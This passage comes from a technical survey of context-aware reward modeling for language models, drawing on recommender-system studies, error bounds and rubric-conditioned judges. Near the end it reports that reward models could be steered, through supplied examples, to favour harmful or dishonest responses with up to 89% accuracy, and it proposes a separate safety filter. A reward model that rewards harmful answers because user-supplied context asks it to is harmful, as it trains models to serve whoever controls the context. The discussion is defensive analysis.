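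Ono and colleagues' correction uses two models. They train the first on all the imagined ratings, to predict a person's rating of a dish in an imagined state. They train the second on the matched pairs, where the quantity to predict is the real rating minus the imagined one. Both models receive facts about the person, the dish and the degree of hunger. The final prediction is the sum:

predicted real rating = predicted imagined rating + predicted difference.

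If the first model predicts 2.6 for curry rice and the second predicts a difference of −0.3, the system uses 2.3. Because the second model also takes the dish and the state as inputs, it can in principle learn that people overrate some dishes more than others, or overrate dishes only when they imagine being hungry.

They trained the first model on 4,028 imagined ratings and the second on 1,908 matched pairs, then predicted the 212 real ratings they had held back. Over ten random splits, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 5.6%, from 0.787 to 0.743. Two older methods did equally well, with errors of 0.740. Both train a separate model on the real ratings and combine it with the first model in a weighted average. One averages the models' internal probabilities and the other their predictions. The difference model's practical advantage is that it has no weight to tune.

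Most of the improvement may have come simply from subtracting a constant. If a model trained on imagined ratings predicts 0.20 points too high on average, subtracting 0.20 from every prediction lowers the mean squared error by 0.20², or 0.04. The full correction lowered it by 0.044. Subtracting a constant would not help a reward model trained on pairs.

The experiment also doesn't show how small the matched sample can be, since it had about one matched pair for every two imagined ratings. The 2009 comparison didn't include a model trained only on the real ratings, although Ono and colleagues state that their earlier combined models had beaten models trained on real or imagined ratings alone.

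Asoh later found a hierarchical Bayesian model effective for the same purpose. It estimates the real and imagined effects separately but assumes they are related, so imagined ratings help estimate the real effects where real ratings are scarce. A simpler option is to record how each judgment arose. *Context-Aware Collaborative Filtering Using Context Similarity*, a comparison of recommenders, uses the food surveys as a test dataset and treats real and imagined hunger as two separate dimensions of context. A reward model could likewise receive a field marked "real" or "imagined" during training, and the developer would always set it to "real" in use. This works only if the training data contain enough real judgments for the model to learn how they differ from imagined ones.

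### When the recorded context is the wrong one

Ratings based on real experience create another problem, because people may not rate an item in the situation in which they used it. Someone who joins a film website on a Tuesday evening and rates thirty films did not watch them all that evening, but the log will attach "weekday, evening, at home" to every rating. Fernández-Tobías, Campos and colleagues (2013), in *A Contextual Modeling Approach for Model-based Recommender Systems*, pointed out that research on context-aware recommenders had generally relied on such data.

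They asked about the context of use instead. Seventy-two people gave 713 ratings of films they had seen and musicians they had listened to, and stated when they preferred to watch or listen, and with whom or where. Adding time to the film data raised the accuracy of their best classifier from 59.6% to 63.9% in predicting whether a person would rate a film at or above their own average. But "when do you prefer to watch this?" is about a habit, so people answer by generalizing from memory, which brings back some of the weakness of imagined situations. Since people named only the context that suited each item, the data also provide little evidence about where an item would be unwelcome.

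Attaching the wrong context makes context look less important than it is. Suppose that in the earlier example of novices and experts, the log records the wrong group 20% of the time. Among people recorded as novices, 77% would prefer response A instead of 90%, and among people recorded as experts, 25% would prefer it instead of 1%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 89 percentage points to 52. A reward model fitted to these labels would score A above B by 1.2 points for novices instead of 2.2, and B above A by 1.1 points for experts instead of 4.6.

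So this error and exaggeration bias estimates in opposite directions. A factor may appear very important in a survey of imagined situations but barely important in the logs, and its true importance may lie between the two. Agreement between the survey and the logs isn't very reassuring either if both contain errors of unknown size.

Chatbot data can go wrong in the same way. A user may click "thumbs up" on code before running it, or ask for medical advice in a panic and rate it once calm. Annotators paid to judge old conversations work at a different time and place from the user, and can only guess at the user's situation.

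### What datasets of identified people record

Two public datasets avoid part of this problem by linking judgments to individual people. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted language models to behave. They then held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and scored the responses to messages they had just written, so there was no gap between use and rating.

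Community Alignment, the five-country dataset of Zhang, Milli and colleagues, identifies its annotators by number and records facts such as their age, education and political views. Where many people judged the same responses, almost none of them had asked the question themselves.

Both datasets thus record a lot about who was judging but very little about the situation. PRISM marks whether a conversation was open-ended, about values or about a controversial topic. Neither dataset has a field for how urgent a question was, what the person meant to do with the answer, or what mood they were in. Many PRISM participants probably had no pressing need for an answer, because they were talking to the models as part of a paid study.

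A profile survey can't fill this gap if people's needs change from day to day. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Echo-N1*, a report on a companionship chatbot. They hold that people lack stable insight into the kind of empathy they need. A user may say that they like enthusiastic, emotional replies but then want calm, practical advice during a stressful week. A reward model that relies on the self-description would still reward enthusiasm that week.

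Their remedy is to infer the need from the recent conversation. The reward model writes a profile of the user from the preceding messages, then judges whether a response suits that profile. The argument is plausible, and it fits Asoh's finding that people describe their reactions in a tidied-up form. However, the Echo-N1 team assumed it and did not test it by comparing what users said they wanted with what they later chose. An inferred profile can also be wrong, and the user may never learn what the system has assumed about them.

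### Role players and simulated users

Ono's participants imagined a state that everybody knows well, but an annotator who has to judge "as a frightened patient" or "as a beginner" must imagine being somebody else, which is harder. The annotator might overact, choosing the simplest possible answer because beginners are supposed to like simple answers, which would exaggerate the effect of context. Or the annotator might forget the role and choose what they like themselves, which would hide the effect. In Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues argue that annotators who judge empathy on another person's behalf inevitably drift toward their own preferences. The food surveys can't show which error is more common, because nobody in them played another person.

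To avoid the drift, Zhang and colleagues gave the job to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It read a conversation, described the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, and wrote five replies ranging from poor to excellent. The conversation's original annotator then checked the results. The model also rewrote the weaker replies into a "golden" version, which the team matched with lower-scoring replies to make preference pairs.

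The human check is valuable, but approving a finished analysis is easier than producing one, and a reviewer may miss a plausible mistake. The model's quality ratings were also sometimes unreliable. When it tried to improve replies it had already rated 4 or 5 out of 5, it often made them worse, sometimes lowering them to a 3, so the team stopped it from rewriting anything rated above 3. A similar objection applies to generated preference reversal pairs, where the ranking of the same two responses reverses in a second context, because generating a pair means deciding in advance how people in each context ought to choose.

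Comparisons with real people give reason for caution. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, built language model "twins" of survey participants from extensive data about each person. They asked the twins and the people the same questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

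Low variation in simulated answers can exaggerate the effect of context. Suppose a simulator always gives the more likely answer for the group it is simulating. Every simulated novice would prefer A and every simulated expert B, although in reality one novice in ten prefers B. Knowing the group would then appear to remove all the uncertainty about the label, when it really removes 68%. The problem would be worse for a Bradley–Terry model, because no finite difference in scores makes a choice certain, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. The twin studies did not vary the situation in this way, so it is still unknown whether simulated users exaggerate the effect of context more than people who imagine it. A developer can test this for a particular simulator by applying the same matched comparison to the simulated judgments as to the imagined ones.

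### Collecting a matched sample

The food surveys can be adapted to preference pairs as follows.

1. Choose a factor whose conditions arise often by themselves, such as whether the user is in a hurry. Ask about it before showing any responses, so that the responses can't influence the answer.
2. Have people compare two responses while they are in one condition, and compare other pairs while imagining the opposite condition.
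3. Invite them back when their real condition has changed, and swap the real and imagined questions. Repeat a few imagined questions unchanged, to measure ordinary inconsistency.
4. Collect imagined judgments on many more prompts from a larger group.
5. Learn the difference between real and imagined judgments from most of the matched prompts, and test it on the rest. Apply it to the larger collection only if it improves the predictions of real choices there.

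In this invented example, 200 people each compare a short answer with a thorough one for five prompts per condition, once in the real situation and once imagining it. That gives 1,000 matched pairs of judgments per condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the short answer's score exceeds the thorough answer's by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of people who prefer the short answer.

| Condition | Prefer short, imagined | Prefer short, real | Imagined lead | Real lead | Correction |
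|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 88% | 75% | 1.99 | 1.10 | −0.89 |
| Not in a hurry | 32% | 40% | −0.75 | −0.41 | +0.35 |

Being in a hurry changes the lead by 2.75 points when people imagine it but by only 1.50 when they really are in a hurry, so these people exaggerate its effect by a factor of about 1.8. No constant adjustment could correct both rows, because the corrections they need have opposite signs.

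The developer can use the real judgments for the matched prompts and apply the correction to similar prompts that have only imagined judgments. For a new prompt, if 90% of people who imagine being in a hurry prefer the short answer, its lead is 2.20. The corrected lead is 2.20 − 0.89 = 1.31, which corresponds to 79%, so the short answer is still the better choice.

For another prompt, only 60% of the people imagining a hurry prefer the short answer. The correction changes its lead from 0.41 to −0.49, so the developer would now expect 62% of people who are really in a hurry to prefer the thorough answer. The 95% margin of error on the correction of −0.89 is about ±0.24 if all 1,000 judgments in the matched sample are independent, but about ±0.53 if each person's five judgments carry only as much information as one. With the wider margin, the corrected lead could still be slightly above zero,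 even before allowing for sampling error in the 60%. The developer should spend the budget for real judgments on prompts like this one, where the correction changes the choice.

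## Giving the situation to the model

A reward model responds to the situation only if the recorded context affects its scores. Recommender researchers distinguish three points where context can affect recommendations, and each has a counterpart in reward modeling.

| Method | Input | Operation | Output | Reward model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | All ratings with their contexts, and the current context | Discard ratings from other contexts and train an ordinary recommender on the rest | Predictions for the current context | A separate dataset or reward model for each situation |
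| Post-filtering | Predictions from an ordinary recommender trained on all ratings, and the current context | Drop or demote items that don't suit the context | An adjusted list | A correction to a general score |
| Contextual modeling | All ratings with their contexts, and the current context | Train one model on user, item and context together | Predictions that vary with the context | A description of the context in the input |

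### How each method works

Exact pre-filtering keeps only the ratings that people gave in the current context. When a customer is shopping for a gift, the shop uses only gift purchases. Siththaranjan and colleagues did the same with reward models, training one on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and another on its harmlessness labels. Such a model must reflect its situation, because it has no other data. But nothing learned in one situation helps in another. If a developer records three factors with four conditions each, there are 64 situations, and 30,000 comparisons leave about 470 for each. Each of the 64 models then has to learn separately that a correct answer beats a wrong one.

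Post-filtering uses all the data to make a general prediction and brings in the context afterwards. Panniello, Tuzhilin and Gorgoglione, in *Comparing Context-Aware Recommender Systems in Terms of Accuracy and Diversity*, tested two versions. Both look at a customer's neighbors, the customers with the most similar purchases, and estimate the probability that the customer would choose an item in the current context:

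P = neighbors who chose the item in this context / all neighbors.

Suppose the general prediction is 4.0 for a novel and 2.0 for a scarf. Of the customer's 20 neighbors, three have bought the novel as a gift and eight have bought the scarf as one, so P is 0.15 for the novel and 0.40 for the scarf. The filter version drops items whose P is below a threshold and leaves the rest in their original order. The novel stays first with a threshold of 0.1 but is removed with one of 0.2. The weight version multiplies each prediction by P, which gives 0.6 for the novel and 0.8 for the scarf, so the scarf moves ahead.

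The filter carries over directly to choosing the best of several responses, because a developer can discard candidates that don't suit the situation before comparing scores. Multiplying scores by suitability doesn't carry over, because adding the same number to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the preferences unchanged but can change which response has the highest product. If responses A and B score 2 and 1, and their suitability is 0.4 and 0.9, the products are 0.8 and 0.9, so B wins. Subtracting 3 from both scores changes the products to −0.4 and −1.8, so A wins.

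Adding the logarithm of the suitability avoids this problem. A's lead is then 1 + log 0.4 − log 0.9 = 0.19, wherever the zero lies. This is also the natural equivalent of the recommender's multiplication, because adding log P to a response's score multiplies the odds in its favor by P.

A correction works best when the general score is mostly right. In the example of novices and experts, the general score puts A ahead by 0.18 points, but A's true lead is 2.20 for novices and −4.60 for experts. The correction for experts would have to be −4.78, so it would contain nearly all the information.

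Contextual modeling keeps all the data in one model. Panniello and colleagues' versions build a separate profile for each customer in each context, so Ann buying gifts and Ann buying for herself count as two shoppers. To predict what Ann will buy as a gift, the system searches for the profiles most similar to her gift profile, called neighbors. In the simplest version, neighbors can come from any context, so Bob's purchases for himself may help if they resemble Ann's gifts. Three other versions control how many neighbors come from each context.

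A reward model that receives a written description of the situation shares information across situations even more freely, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Given a description such as "the user is a pharmacist", it can also use what the underlying language model learned about pharmacists from other text, even if no judgment in the training data came from a pharmacist.

### Comparing the three on shopping data

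Panniello and colleagues tested the methods on three collections of purchases:

- 556 students chose 31,925 products on Amazon in simulated purchases, stating whether each was for themselves or a gift.
- A European electronics shop supplied about 10,000 purchases by 1,500 customers. The context was the season.
- A shop for comics and related goods supplied about 50,000 purchases by 5,000 customers. The context was the section of the site the customer was in.

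The first two collections also had a finer level of context. The student data recorded, for example, whether a gift was for a partner, a friend or a parent, and the electronics shop data divided each season into holiday and non-holiday months.

The system had two tasks: recommending every item it considered good, and recommending only the best four. Three collections, two tasks and two levels of detail would give twelve experimental regions, but the comics data had only one level of detail, which left ten.

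Panniello and colleagues measured accuracy mainly with the F-measure. Precision is the share of recommended items that the customer went on to choose, and recall is the share of chosen items that the system had recommended. The F-measure is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high. These are the averages for the two collections with both levels of context:

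| Method | Coarse context | Fine context | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pre-filtering | 40.2% | 28.3% | 30% |
| Filter post-filtering | 46.2% | 37.7% | 18% |
| Weight post-filtering | 34.3% | 22.5% | 34% |
| First contextual model | 47.7% | 31.4% | 34% |

Panniello and colleagues attribute the losses to a shortage of data. Finer contexts each contain fewer purchases, which hurts any method that needs context to generate its predictions. The filter is affected least because it generates predictions from all the purchases and uses context only to remove some items.

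The detailed results support this explanation. In the students' data, the finer context raised the share of empty customer-item combinations from 71% to 84%, and the first contextual model lost 21.7 percentage points in finding all good items. In the electronics data, the share of empty combinations rose only from 86% to 87%, and the same model lost only 4.9 points.

However, training on all the data is not enough to protect a method. Weight post-filtering also trains on all the data, and it lost as much as the contextual model. It multiplies every prediction by P, so an unreliable estimate of P can disturb the whole ranking, whereas in the filter a bad estimate matters only if it puts an item on the wrong side of the threshold. This suggests that when a reward model has few judgments from a situation, using them to rule out unsuitable responses is safer than using them to adjust every score.

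A contextual model was the most accurate in five of the ten regions, and the filter was the most accurate in two. In the other three, the difference between them was not statistically significant. Exact pre-filtering was never the most accurate.

This count is biased toward contextual modeling, because Panniello and colleagues tested four versions of it and compared the best one in each region with the filter. A developer has to choose one version in advance. The first contextual model, used in every region, would have beaten the filter in five regions and lost to it in five.

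The filter was accurate, but its recommendations were less varied. One measure of variety was Simpson's index, which is based on the probability that two randomly chosen recommendations belong to different product categories. With fine context, the filter scored 65%, while every other method scored about 95%. When Panniello and colleagues standardized accuracy and diversity and averaged the two, a contextual model came first in nine regions out of ten, and they recommend contextual modeling as the best general choice. A reward model that vetoes too much could similarly leave the language model with only a few safe formulas.

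Differences between the collections are hard to interpret because the data were not all divided the same way. For the electronics and comics shops, the systems learned from earlier purchases and predicted later ones. The students' purchases all fell within a few months, so Panniello and colleagues divided them at random, which lets a system use later purchases to predict earlier ones. Both regions that the filter won outright come from the students' data, so its advantage there might not hold when a system has to predict future purchases.

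The comics results are also inconsistent. Averaged over both tasks, the filter's F-measure is 68.6% in the breakdown by collection but 54.1% in the one by region, and the second contextual model's is 28.4% by collection but about 50% by region.

### A smaller test with films

Exact pre-filtering can fail badly when data are scarce. In *Context-Aware Movie Recommendations*, Campos, Fernández-Tobías and colleagues (2013) collected 481 ratings of 174 films from 67 people, who also said when and with whom they would prefer to watch each film. Using both kinds of context, exact pre-filtering predicted a rating of 4 for every film. So few ratings matched any given context that the system usually had to fall back on the average of the whole dataset, 3.83, which rounds to 4.

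Exact pre-filtering predicted ratings correctly 44.7% of the time, slightly more often than the same recommender without context, but only because 44.7% of all the ratings were 4. Campos and colleagues also reported the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a system separates cases of different classes and is 0.5 for guessing. Exact pre-filtering scored 0.462 and the recommender without context scored 0.494.

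The choice of algorithm mattered much more than how context was used. Without context, a nearest-neighbor recommender had an AUC of 0.494, matrix factorization 0.626 and a random forest 0.669. With context, their best AUCs were 0.514, 0.642 and 0.672. Adding more context didn't reliably help. The random forest did best when the only context was who the viewer was with, and slightly worse when it also received the time.

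The best nearest-neighbor and matrix factorization results came from item splitting, a more cautious form of pre-filtering. It divides a film's ratings by context only if the two groups differ by more than a set threshold. A developer could apply the same rule to reward models by pooling situations unless their judgments clearly differ. With only 481 ratings, though, none of these small improvements is reliable.

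### Wrong guesses about the context and wrong scores

A system with one reward model for every situation can still misjudge the situation, or judge it correctly and score the responses badly. Pitis and colleagues derived a bound that separates these two errors.

Let D(c) be the true lead of response A over response B in context c, and p(c) the probability of that context given the prompt. Pitis and colleagues take the average over contexts as the correct overall lead:

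D = Σ p(c) D(c).

The model has its own estimates of both, marked here with a prime, and arrives at D′ = Σ p′(c) D′(c). To compare the two leads, subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Σ p(c) D′(c):

D − D′ = Σ p(c) [D(c) − D′(c)] + Σ [p(c) − p′(c)] D′(c).

The size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes of its terms, so

|D − D′| ≤ Σ p(c) |D(c) − D′(c)| + Σ |p(c) − p′(c)| |D′(c)|.

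The term with D(c) − D′(c) is the error in scoring, averaged over the contexts that actually occur. The term with p(c) − p′(c) is the error in inferring the context, and it has more weight in contexts where the model scores one response much higher than the other.

In the earlier example of novices and experts, A's true average lead over B is −0.52, so B is the better choice. If the reward model scores the responses perfectly for both groups but uses a novice share of 80% instead of the true 60%, it calculates a lead of 0.8 × 2.197 − 0.2 × 4.595 = 0.84. This is 1.36 points too high, and the model wrongly ranks A above B.

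The bound gives the same figure. The scoring term is zero, and the guessing term is 0.2 × 2.197 + 0.2 × 4.595 = 1.36. A much smaller mistake would have changed the choice, since A moves ahead once the model's estimate of the share of novices exceeds 67.7%.

Bad scoring can lead to the same mistake. If the model has the shares right but scores A only 3 points behind for experts, it calculates 0.6 × 2.197 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.12 and again chooses A.

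The guessing term shows which mistakes about context matter. When the asker's situation is definite and the model scores perfectly, mistaking an expert for a novice produces an error of 6.79 points, the full difference between the two leads. Confusing two kinds of expert who want the same response adds no error. A developer training a model to infer context can therefore concentrate on distinctions that change the lead, just as when choosing questions to ask the user.

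The bound also describes a trade-off in how detailed the context should be. With no context, there is nothing to guess, but all the ambiguity remains in the scoring. If the context stated which response is preferred, scoring would be trivial, but guessing the context would be as hard as writing the right answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that between these extremes, the difficulty shifts smoothly from scoring to guessing as the context becomes more detailed.

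The bound limits the size of the error but doesn't determine which response the model picks. Errors in guessing and scoring can cancel, so a model may pick the right response even when both are wrong. The bound also takes the average lead as the goal, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ordinary reward model training follows the Borda count instead.

### Training a model to use a context description

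The bound is a reason to measure scoring separately, by giving the model the context. Pitis and colleagues did this with preference reversal pairs, for which GPT-4 Turbo generated two responses and two contexts, with a different response preferred in each context. The context was either a short criterion for what the response should do or a scenario describing why someone was asking.

They started from an existing reward model with seven billion parameters, based on the language model Mistral, and trained it further on about 34,000 examples. Besides reversal pairs, these included ordinary comparisons from a dataset called UltraFeedback. The following shares of correct choices are from 2024:

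| Type of context | No context | Context, before further training | Context, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short criterion | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Scenario | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| System prompt | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% |

With the scenarios, the model also has to work out what a person in that position would want. This fits the conjectured trade-off, as does the size of the gap between criteria and scenarios before training.

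The system prompts give the best evidence that the skill transfers, because they come from a dataset by other researchers. For the criteria and scenarios, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test examples in the same way. People agreed with the labels for criteria and scenarios 97% and 95% of the time in samples of 100, so the trained model had little room to improve. The gain of 11 percentage points on system prompts is a more realistic guide to what a developer could expect from new kinds of context.

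A further experiment used 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, which don't describe the voter's situation. GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. With this guess, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw the vote before writing the context, accuracy rose to 90.9%.

The 90.9% is an upper limit on what better guesses of the context could achieve. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions after looking at the vote, so they may reveal which response won. Better guesses may therefore add much less than 13 points, and guessing the context may not be the main obstacle.

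### Instructions to reward bad answers

A model can be highly accurate when given a sensible context without using that context properly. A good response is often good in many situations, so the model can get those cases right from the response alone. Pitis and colleagues therefore added contexts that contradicted ordinary judgments. One was a request for nonsense and random ratings, and the other was a request for examples of bad answers, with higher ratings for poor responses.

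The table shows how often each model still favored the original winner when given these instructions on Chatbot Arena and on Preference Bench, a synthetic set of comparisons with fairly clear winners. The correct result is 50% for the nonsense instruction and as low as possible for the instruction to reward bad answers.

| Model | Nonsense, Arena | Nonsense, Preference Bench | Bad answers, Arena | Bad answers, Preference Bench |
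|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 66.7% | 80.8% | 64.8% | 50.5% |
| The same after context training | 53.5% | 54.2% | 51.8% | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 54.3% | 73.8% | 69.8% | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.8% | 49.3% | 39.3% | 30.9% |

The small Llama model failed most clearly. When instructed to reward bad answers, it still chose the good one in 86.5% of Preference Bench cases, compared with 88.3% under normal conditions. Context training helped the Mistral model considerably, but on Chatbot Arena the model only moved from favoring good answers to choosing almost at random.

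The nonsense instruction is less informative because it combines two requests, one for nonsensical responses and one for random ratings. A model that follows the first should favor the less sensible answer, giving a result below 50%, while a model that follows the second should get 50%. The instruction to reward bad answers is a better test because it has only one reasonable interpretation.

These models are two years old, and current ones may follow such instructions much better. The testing method is still useful because a developer can apply it to any reward model that accepts a context.

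### Raw profiles and derived rubrics

A criterion specifies what the reward model should look for. In practice, a system more often has raw material, such as a user's past questions, and someone or something has to work out what it implies for the current question. An experiment in *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this inference can go badly wrong.

Each test case had a question and two responses of similar general quality, only one of which addressed that user's needs. Ma and colleagues tested existing reward models with and without a profile of the ten most relevant items from the user's history. Adding the profile lowered accuracy. Their explanation is that these models had been trained on plain pairs of prompts and responses, so an unfamiliar block of old questions disrupted the scoring.

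In another condition, a separate planner model read the user's profile and current question, then wrote a rubric listing the points the response should cover for that user. When the reward models received the rubric instead of the profile, their accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no user information.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the rubric format, because Ma and colleagues trained the planner on other users' profiles together with the correct rubrics, while the reward models had no training in reading profiles. So they also trained reward models with profiles in the input. Adding the profile improved results in 12 of 15 combinations of training method and subject area when the base was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but in only five of 15 with a three-billion-parameter one. Training can reduce the harm from raw profiles, but it doesn't reliably make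 them useful.

A concise profile can help even without a planner. Pitis and colleagues invented five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose responses as each user would. Their context-trained model matched 80.3% of these choices with the profile and 52.8% without it. It matched 76.2% when GPT-4 wrote the profile from 32 of the user's earlier choices, and 63.7% when GPT-4 used only two. These users were simulated and had consistent tastes, which real people may not have, but the result suggests that a reward model can use a short summary more easily than the history behind it.

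Ma and colleagues also measured how much a correct rubric would help. When Gemini 3 Flash, the language model acting as judge, received the correct rubric and the profile, it chose correctly in 97.8% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the subject area. Without either, it chose correctly in 72.4% to 75.9%. In terms of the error bound, scoring adds little error here, and most of the error comes from guessing what the user needs. The test somewhat overstates the rubric's value, because Gemini 3 Flash had also written the responses, one to follow the rubric and the other to avoid it.

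### Reward models conditioned on rubrics and principles

Several recent reward models take such instructions as input. The one in *RewardAnything* (2025) takes a principle in plain language, a prompt and a set of responses, and scores each response by how well it follows the principle. Its benchmark, RABench, tests whether the model can apply principles that were not in its training data, which a developer needs it to do when a new situation arises.

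A rubric breaks the judgment into parts. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula

r(prompt, response) = Σ w(k) s(k),

where s(k) is the response's score on criterion k and w(k) is the weight of that criterion. Context can enter through the choice of criteria or through their weights. In this invented example, a plain answer A and a technical answer B to a medical question each get 0 or 1 on three criteria:

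| Criterion | A | B | Weight for a patient | Weight for a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains every term | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Gives exact doses and interactions | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |

For a patient, A scores 5 and B scores 3.5. For a doctor, A scores 3.5 and B scores 6. The judge only has to check whether each response explains its terms and gives doses, and the results are the same whoever is asking. Only the weights depend on the situation, and a developer can inspect and correct them. However, a quality missing from the rubric, such as a reassuring tone for a frightened patient, does not affect the score.

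A rubric can only reflect information available to whoever writes it. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model writes a rubric from the prompt, and another uses it to decide which of two responses is better. If a doctor and a patient type the same question, they get the same rubric. To make such a system context-aware, the developer would have to give the context to the model that writes the rubric. *OpenRubrics* also allows rubrics to be stored to save time, and each stored rubric would then have to be specific to its context.

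*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), a report on an open language model with a trillion parameters, describes using rubrics to guide the reward model toward subtle aspects of what the user wants. *AdaPRA* (2026) extends the approach to AI agents that carry out data science tasks in many steps. Its reward model receives rubrics as input, judges the agent's steps and the files it produces, and can revise the rubrics along the way. Revisable rubrics are closer to Dourish's view of context than a fixed list, because what counts can change as the work proceeds.

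A reward model's ability to use a rubric is of little value if nobody supplies one. Ma and colleagues tested R3, a family of reward models designed to judge by a given rubric, without giving the models any information about the user. The largest version, with 14 billion parameters, chose correctly in 66.9% to 71.9% of cases. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an ordinary reward model half its size, chose correctly in 66.0% to 75.0%.

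A badly written rubric can also make a good judge fail. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a rubric as the specification of a measurement, so changing the rubric changes what the same judge measures. Its method is to audit a judge together with its rubric, edit the rubric where the audit finds a failure, and test again. A context-aware reward model therefore needs a separate check for each situation's rubric, because a judge that works well with the patient's rubric may still fail with the doctor's.

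### Earlier judgments as the context

A developer who has no description of the situation may still have some judgments from it. The developer can include these in the input as examples, since language models are good at picking up patterns from examples. But Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that reward models can benefit from such examples without learning the preferences they express.

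Small reward models, with half a billion and one billion parameters, were trained to predict a user's choice from that user's earlier comparisons. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" in those comparisons were then swapped, with the text left unchanged. The input now described a user with the opposite tastes, so most of the correct predictions should have reversed, but only 14% did.

The models did use the examples in training. On one dataset, adding them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing users by their earlier questions.

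Their alternative turns the earlier judgments into a temporary change in some of the model's weights. In the simplified case that they analyze, with a single block of the network, the effect is a correction to the general score:

correction = constant × Σ [similarity to the chosen response − similarity to the rejected response],

where the sum runs over the user's earlier comparisons. If a new response has a similarity of 0.8 to a response the user once chose and 0.3 to the one they rejected, that comparison contributes 0.5 to the sum. This is a form of post-filtering, and it resembles the recommender's use of neighbors, with similar responses taking the place of similar customers. Swapping all the labels reverses the sign of the correction.

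With this method, 78% of the initially correct predictions changed after the swap. Part of that follows directly from the formula, so accuracy on new comparisons is better evidence. The smaller model's accuracy on these rose from 53% to 75% on one dataset, 60% to 64% on another and 51% to 61% on the third. All three datasets use simulated preferences.

Examples in the input can steer a reward model if training prepares the model to use them. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained models with three and four billion parameters on inputs that each included up to 16 example judgments. Each model outputs a measure of confidence along with its score, and a penalty during training discourages overconfidence. When the examples favored harmful or dishonest responses, the models followed this reversed preference on new pairs with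 up to 89% accuracy.

The two results are compatible. Wang and colleagues' models had to infer each user's taste from examples with little in common, and could do well in training by recognizing users. Hong and colleagues' reversed examples all illustrated one broad principle, such as preferring the more harmful response, and their models were larger. Examples are therefore likely to convey a simple, general standard more reliably than an individual's taste.

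Examples also take up space and may not help where the general standard already applies. On RM-Bench, a test of ordinary response quality, Hong and colleagues' model scored 60.5% with one example and 70.8% with 64, while a conventional reward model scored 70.2% without any.

The 89% figure also suggests a danger, because a reward model that follows whatever context it receives will reward harmful answers if the context calls for them, and in many applications the user supplies part of the context. One safeguard combines two of the methods. The context-aware model judges which response suits the situation, and a separate safety model, which receives no context, removes any response that scores below a fixed threshold. The threshold would have to be lenient enough to allow answers to a doctor's legitimate questions, so the developer would still need a trustworthy way to identify doctors before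 making it stricter for everyone else.

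## Learning when each user and situation has few judgments

Predictions become less accurate as the context becomes finer, because each situation then has fewer judgments. With many factors, there are more situations than anyone could collect judgments for. Free University of Bozen-Bolzano's *Context-Aware Dataset* (2019) lists the values of the 14 factors in the travel app South Tyrol Suggests, including two for distance, six for weather and nine for the goal of the trip. The factors have 59 values in total, and multiplying the number of values for each factor gives 167,961,600 possible situations. The app covered about 27,000 places, but *Techniques for cold-starting context-aware mobile recommender systems for tourism* (Braunhofer, Elahi and Ricci, 2014) reports that it started with only a few hundred ratings that included the context.

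The system therefore has to use judgments from one situation to predict preferences in others. Every method for doing this assumes that situations have something in common. A stronger assumption leaves fewer parameters to learn, but causes larger prediction errors if it is wrong.

### Merging conditions and splitting items

The simplest remedy is to merge similar conditions, for example by treating "burning", "hot" and "warm" as one temperature. Merging alone is not enough for this app, because even if each of its 14 factors had only two values, there would be 2¹⁴ = 16,384 situations.

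Whether two conditions should share an average depends on how much they differ and how many ratings each has. Let each condition have n ratings, let σ² be the variance of a single rating, and let d be the true difference between the two averages. Separate averages have an expected squared error of σ²/n. The merged average has half that variance but is off by d/2 for each condition, so its expected squared error is σ²/(2n) + d²/4. Merging is better when

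d < σ √(2/n).

If σ is 1 and each condition has eight ratings, the designer should merge the conditions unless they differ by more than 0.5 points. With 200 ratings per condition, a difference of 0.1 points is enough to keep them separate.

A similar rule applies to preference pairs. When people are about evenly split, the estimated lead of one response over another has a variance of about 4/n. Pooling two conditions is then better if their leads differ by less than √(8/n). With 50 judgments per condition, the limit is 0.4 points, roughly the gap between a 50% and a 60% preference.

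A system can also merge conditions partially. Braunhofer and colleagues describe Differential Context Weighting, which uses ratings from all conditions but gives more weight to ratings from conditions more similar to the current one. If a place has a rating of 5 in rain, 4 in snow and 2 in sunshine, and it is raining now, weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a prediction of (5 + 3.2 + 0.2) / 1.9, or about 4.4. The plain average is about 3.7.

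Item splitting works in the opposite direction, dividing an item's ratings only where the data show a difference. For each condition, the system compares the ratings given under it with all the item's other ratings:

t = |mean inside − mean outside| / √(s²₁/n₁ + s²₂/n₂),

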